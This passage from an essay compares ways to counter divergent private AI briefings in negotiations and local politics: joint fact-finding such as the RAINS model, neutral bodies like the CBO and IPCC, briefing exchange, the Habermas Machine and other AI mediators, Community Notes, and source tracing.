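The model searches for the cheapest set of cuts that keeps every Dⱼ below a chosen limit. Suppose one country can cut a tonne of sulphur for €500 and a fifth of its sulphur lands on a certain lake, while another can cut a tonne for €300 but only a twentieth lands there. Keeping a tonne off the lake costs €2,500 in the first country and €6,000 in the second, so the first should cut more even though each tonne it cuts costs more.

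Britain and Norway both worked with the model, even though Britain had good reason to dislike it and Norway had good reason to like it. Scientific academies from East and West had founded the institute together in 1972. Governments supplied the data on their own emissions, costs and ecosystems, so they could not easily dismiss the inputs as foreign propaganda, and other research groups ran rival models. Perhaps most importantly, RAINS left the political choice to the governments, which decided to aim at closing 60% of the gap between current sulphur levels and what nature could tolerate. Several then accepted smaller or later cuts than that aim implied, and Britain got until 2010 to make its 80% cut.

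These cases are encouraging but weak as evidence. People tend to write about negotiations that worked, often because they took part in them, and nobody can rerun the talks without the model. The MIT case is only partly joint fact-finding, because the delegates adopted an existing model. Neither case shows whether the method works when each delegation has its own AI system to reinterpret the shared result.

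### Bodies that serve both sides

Unlike joint fact-finding, which starts again with every dispute, a standing body can keep its reputation from one dispute to the next. One party can more easily believe such a body if it has contradicted the other party when that party appointed its director. The US Congressional Budget Office has estimated the cost of bills for both parties since 1975. In 1994, under a director whom a Democratic Congress had appointed, it found that President Clinton's health plan would add $74 billion to deficits over six years, although the administration had promised savings.

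Opponents do use the Congressional Budget Office's figures, partly because the budget rules of Congress oblige them to, so the figures can serve as a shared test even without trust. But the rules have gaps. In 2017 the House passed a health bill without waiting for the office's estimate of the final version. In 2025 the office found that the Republican tax and spending law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, compared with existing law. Senate Republicans used a baseline that assumed expiring tax cuts would continue, and on that baseline the law reduced deficits. Both sides could correctly quote figures from the same office, and their argument shifted to how to frame them.

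At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists draft a summary of each report, and government delegates then approve it line by line. The delegates must all agree to each sentence, and the scientists can block any wording that the underlying chapters don't support. By the end, each government knows that every other government has accepted the text, which makes it close to common knowledge among them.

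Critics argue that government approval weakens the text. After the approval session for the 2014 report on cutting emissions, the economist Robert Stavins, one of its authors, complained that governments had removed almost three quarters of the draft summary's section on international cooperation, because any passage could be awkward for some government. Governments also removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The full chapters kept the material, but far fewer people read them. These cuts may not be typical, since Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with approved summaries in 2016 and found that approval generally made the text longer.

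Approving a report doesn't guarantee that governments will rely on it either. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and would only take note of it.

Line-by-line approval would suit a short text that many AI systems will draw on, such as the fixed core of facts for the barrier. Deliberative Polls already have both sides vet a common briefing. For the town, the greater danger is probably that the parties agree to leave something out. If the mayor and the opposition leader both find the 60 homes awkward, they can approve a text that omits the homes, so the resident needs to take part in the approval too.

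### Reading each other's briefings

The parties could also keep separate briefings and let each other see them. Milano and colleagues, who introduced the term epistemic fragmentation, propose a similar "civic model" for online advertising. People can see parts of what others receive and of what the regulator does, so a teacher can once again object to an advertisement aimed at teenagers. Under the "monitoring model", by contrast, a regulator or platform watches what each person receives, and individuals see only their own advertisements. Milano and colleagues suggest four routes to the civic model and say that none would be enough alone. All four also apply to AI briefings, though some apply better than others.

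The first is noisy targeting, in which regulators would allow only broad categories or would make some advertisements reach people outside the intended group. An AI system could likewise tailor its page to a broad role such as "councillor" or "resident" and ignore individual opinions. If thirty councillors share three versions, there are far fewer possible mismatches than if each gets a separate page. Milano and colleagues admit that coarser targeting protects privacy more than it reduces fragmentation, since readers still don't know what the other versions contain. Sending some copies to outsiders helps more. If a party's chatbot writes the same slanted page for 50 supporters, and each copy has a 10% chance of also going to an opponent, the chance that at least one opponent sees it is 99.5% (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), compared with 10% for a page written for a single reader.

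Quotas would limit the targeted share of what people see. A quota for briefings could require half of every page to be identical for everyone, similar to the fixed core.

A ban on targeting would stop chatbots from personalising answers to questions about public decisions. Milano and colleagues point out that a ban on targeted advertisements fails if the surrounding content is also targeted. A ban for chatbots would have the same problem, because the earlier conversation and uploaded documents shape a chatbot's answer even with memory off.

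The last route is to rebuild a public forum with technology. Milano and colleagues give the example of the Citizen Browser Project, in which the news organisation The Markup paid a representative sample of people to install a browser that recorded what platforms showed them. They also cite Facebook's move to shut the project down on privacy grounds. The Princeton audit did something similar for chatbots by collecting answers from people's own ChatGPT accounts. A town could publish simple statistics from such a panel. If the 60 homes appeared in 20% of the answers to the mayor's supporters and 90% of the answers to his opponents, everyone would know to ask about the homes without anyone's conversations becoming public.

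Swapping pages is simpler for a handful of people. It would have given each of the three councillors in the hidden-profile example all eleven findings. The school-merger experiment suggests that people can still change their minds at that point, but no published experiment has tested exchanging AI briefings. In a group of thirty, councillors are unlikely to read 29 extra pages each, but an AI system could merge the pages into one list of findings that shows who received each one.

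The harm from disclosing a briefing depends on what the briefing is for. A negotiator's briefing may contain the least she would accept, and her questions to the AI may reveal more than its answers. In March 2025, *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. He had asked which podcasts to appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. These questions were harmless, but a minister who has seen such records released will probably use a private account for awkward ones.

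The same could happen in the town. If the mayor has to hand over his briefing, he can ask for one page to show and another to use. He might also order a page full of strong arguments to discourage the opposition. The parties could reduce these problems by exchanging only the factual findings and their sources, at the same time, and keeping advice on tactics private. Each side could still withhold a damaging finding without the other knowing. An exchange therefore works best when both sides can already get the underlying study and only need to find out what they have overlooked.

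A neutral AI mediator might get around the secrecy problem. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by the research organisation Forethought, proposes one that would take confidential information from both sides, search for a deal and reveal only the deal it finds. Forethought concedes that the parties would sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, and that no current system is secure enough for high-stakes talks. It also warns that confidential coordination could help companies fix prices or people plot a coup.

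### One AI system between the parties

The best-known AI mediator so far is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, but members never spoke to one another.

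Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model turned the opinions into many candidate group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system then ran a simulated election, using a ranked-choice count in which near-identical statements can't split the vote. Participants ranked the top statements themselves and wrote private criticisms of the winner. The system revised the statement in response, and the group voted again. One question took about 15 minutes.

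The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by giving one member of each of 75 groups the role and offering a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and their statements were shorter, averaging 105 words against the machine's 126. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

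In three further sets of groups, the majority's lead over the minority on an issue grew by about eight percentage points, so the groups became less divided. In one set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change when other participants read each other's opinions without a mediator. This suggests that disclosure alone may not settle a dispute, although these participants exchanged opinions rather than evidence. The convergence may also owe more to the procedure than to AI, because groups converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

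The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of the groups that disagreed, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in a text analysis of the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. The researchers found similar gains in agreement in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Participants' support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, but their opinions on Brexit didn't change.

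None of this shows that people ended up with better facts. The machine doesn't check claims, and the virtual assembly had no fact-finding phase or expert witnesses. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. If nobody in a group has read about the 60 homes, the machine can write a fair and popular statement in favour of the barrier without mentioning the homes. The statement restores mutual awareness, because everyone then knows what the group accepts, but it may do nothing about the earlier selection of facts.

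Participants also can't see what the machine left out, because the opinions stay private. Joongi Shin, a researcher at Aalto University, argues in *AI could help people find common ground during deliberations* that users should be able to see what went into the system as well as its summaries. Enríquez and colleagues, who favour AI-assisted deliberation, note that language models' summaries often under-represent minority views. Minority views received good weight on average in the DeepMind study, but *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that minorities need a guarantee that holds in every deliberation, and proposes algorithms that provide one.

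Political theorists have a more basic complaint. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the machine overvalues agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. A language model even proposed the questions, which the researchers then vetted. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself never made consensus the goal of deliberation. The alternative is to show people where they differ. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the machine with Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's statements and see a map of the resulting camps. In bargaining, such a map may be more useful than a consensus statement, since two sides can write a deal around a known disagreement.

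Later studies have had mixed results, and none repeats the whole experiment. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) rebuilt the machine with a small open model and found that choosing among up to 50 candidate statements was not clearly better than using a single one. This casts some doubt on the simulated election, which the original researchers had found to be the most important part. But the rebuilt version lacked their specially trained models, and computers did the scoring.

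*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitators in groups of three that had five minutes to agree on how to divide real donations among charities. Across two studies with 879 people, facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but it changed some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having the AI facilitator, mostly because it felt inclusive, although the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal. An AI mediator can apparently influence a group's decision while making its members feel more included. These facilitators used ordinary models and joined a live chat, so the result limits expectations for AI mediation in general more than it contradicts the DeepMind study.

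AI facilitation did better in the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, where the task had a right answer. Part of that gain may have come from members agreeing more often, because a group counted as correct only if all three chose the best candidate, and groups with AI help were much more likely to vote unanimously.

In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues studied pairs of people who argued over an online purchase after reading conflicting accounts of it. The buyer had read that he ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey and got a generic one, while the seller had read that the listing never promised a Bryant jersey. Observers compared messages from GPT-4 with messages from novice human mediators, and 71 preferred the AI's while 35 preferred the humans'. However, the AI never mediated a live dispute. A sensible message might calm the buyer and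 seller, but they would still need the original listing to establish who was right.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest ways to fill this gap. An AI system could answer participants' questions from balanced sources that people had vetted beforehand. For large groups, it could find common ground within each of 100 tables of ten residents, then within clusters of ten tables, then across the ten clusters, so that people could inspect the statements at every level. Both ideas are untested, and the researchers warn that whoever supplies the information could be "cooking the books".

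### Notes from both sides and traceable sources

X has a way to approve corrections without a neutral body. It attaches a Community Note to a post when raters who usually disagree both find the note helpful. Its published formula predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the average rating and iᵤ is how generous the user is. The two *f* values place the user and the note on a scale that the algorithm infers from the ratings, which in the United States roughly matches left and right. iₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for politics, and a note generally appears if it reaches about 0.4. Suppose "helpful" counts as 1, "unhelpful" as 0, the average is 0.5, and half the raters support the mayor. If all his supporters and none of his opponents rate a note helpful, its iₙ is 0, because politics explains every rating. A note that everyone rates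 helpful gets 0.5 and appears.

X's Community Notes seem to work when they appear. In a 2025 study, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by almost half after X attached a note. But roughly nine in ten proposed notes never get enough support from both sides to appear, and notes on divisive subjects are the least likely to get it.

AI systems now write some of the notes, and people still vote on them. Forethought proposes extending the idea to the whole internet, with AI predicting which notes readers across the spectrum would find helpful. It puts the cost at one to ten cents per post, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers but perhaps too much for one with a single reader. Private briefings may therefore be too expensive to annotate individually, and a more serious problem is that nobody else can rate notes on a briefing they never see. The notes would therefore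 have to attach to claims that recur in many briefings. A note saying that the €40 million excludes upkeep could then appear wherever an AI system repeats the figure.

Source tracing, one of the tools in Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), also works claim by claim. A reader could select any statement and see the chain of citations behind it, down to the original data, with a reliability rating for each link. The software would split documents into single claims, follow their references and store the results in public databases. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, though it expects errors to accumulate along the chain. A system that traces each link correctly 95% of the time gets a five-link chain right only 77% of the time.

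Tracing would be most useful for preventing double counting. If several residents' figures all led back to one contractor's warning, the council could count that warning once. Tracing would also show two negotiators which findings their briefings share. It can't reveal a finding that a briefing leaves out, because the briefing has no sentence about it to trace.

### How the evidence compares

| Remedy | What it repairs | Record without AI | Tests with AI |
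|---|---|---|---|
| Joint fact-finding | Differing facts, lack of a shared test | Case studies of treaties | None found |
| Standing neutral body | Lack of a shared test | Decades of use, no controlled comparison | None found |
| Reading each other's briefings | Unnoticed omissions | Experiments that supplied missing arguments | None found |
| AI mediator | Not knowing what others accept | Human mediators, with similar convergence in some rounds | Large experiments on agreement, mixed results |
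| Cross-partisan notes | Misleading public claims | Fewer reposts on X | AI-written notes in use on X |
| Source tracing | Double counting, unknown sources | Ordinary citations | Proposal only |

The tests with AI mostly measure whether people agree and how they feel about the process, while the older institutions were built to settle facts. The Deliberative Polls in *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* combined the two approaches. Participants in six middle-income countries received an expert-reviewed briefing, and an AI-assisted platform managed their small-group discussions. Every group had both, so the polls can't show what either contributed. A Finnish experiment by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, separates the effects better by varying whether about 400 students use AI to learn about the subject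 and whether AI helps to combine their views. It then measures both their knowledge and their opinions.

Public bodies would need staff who can run such arrangements and notice when they go wrong. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions currently lack that capacity. For a small town, this favours remedies that need no new software. The mayor and the opposition leader could agree on the river gauge and the consultant's central forecast, each list the weaknesses of their own case, and swap the factual half of their briefings a day before the vote. The treaty cases and the experiments on missing arguments give some reason to expect this to help. It would take the town an afternoon, whereas someone in the room would first have to tell an AI mediator about the 60 homes.
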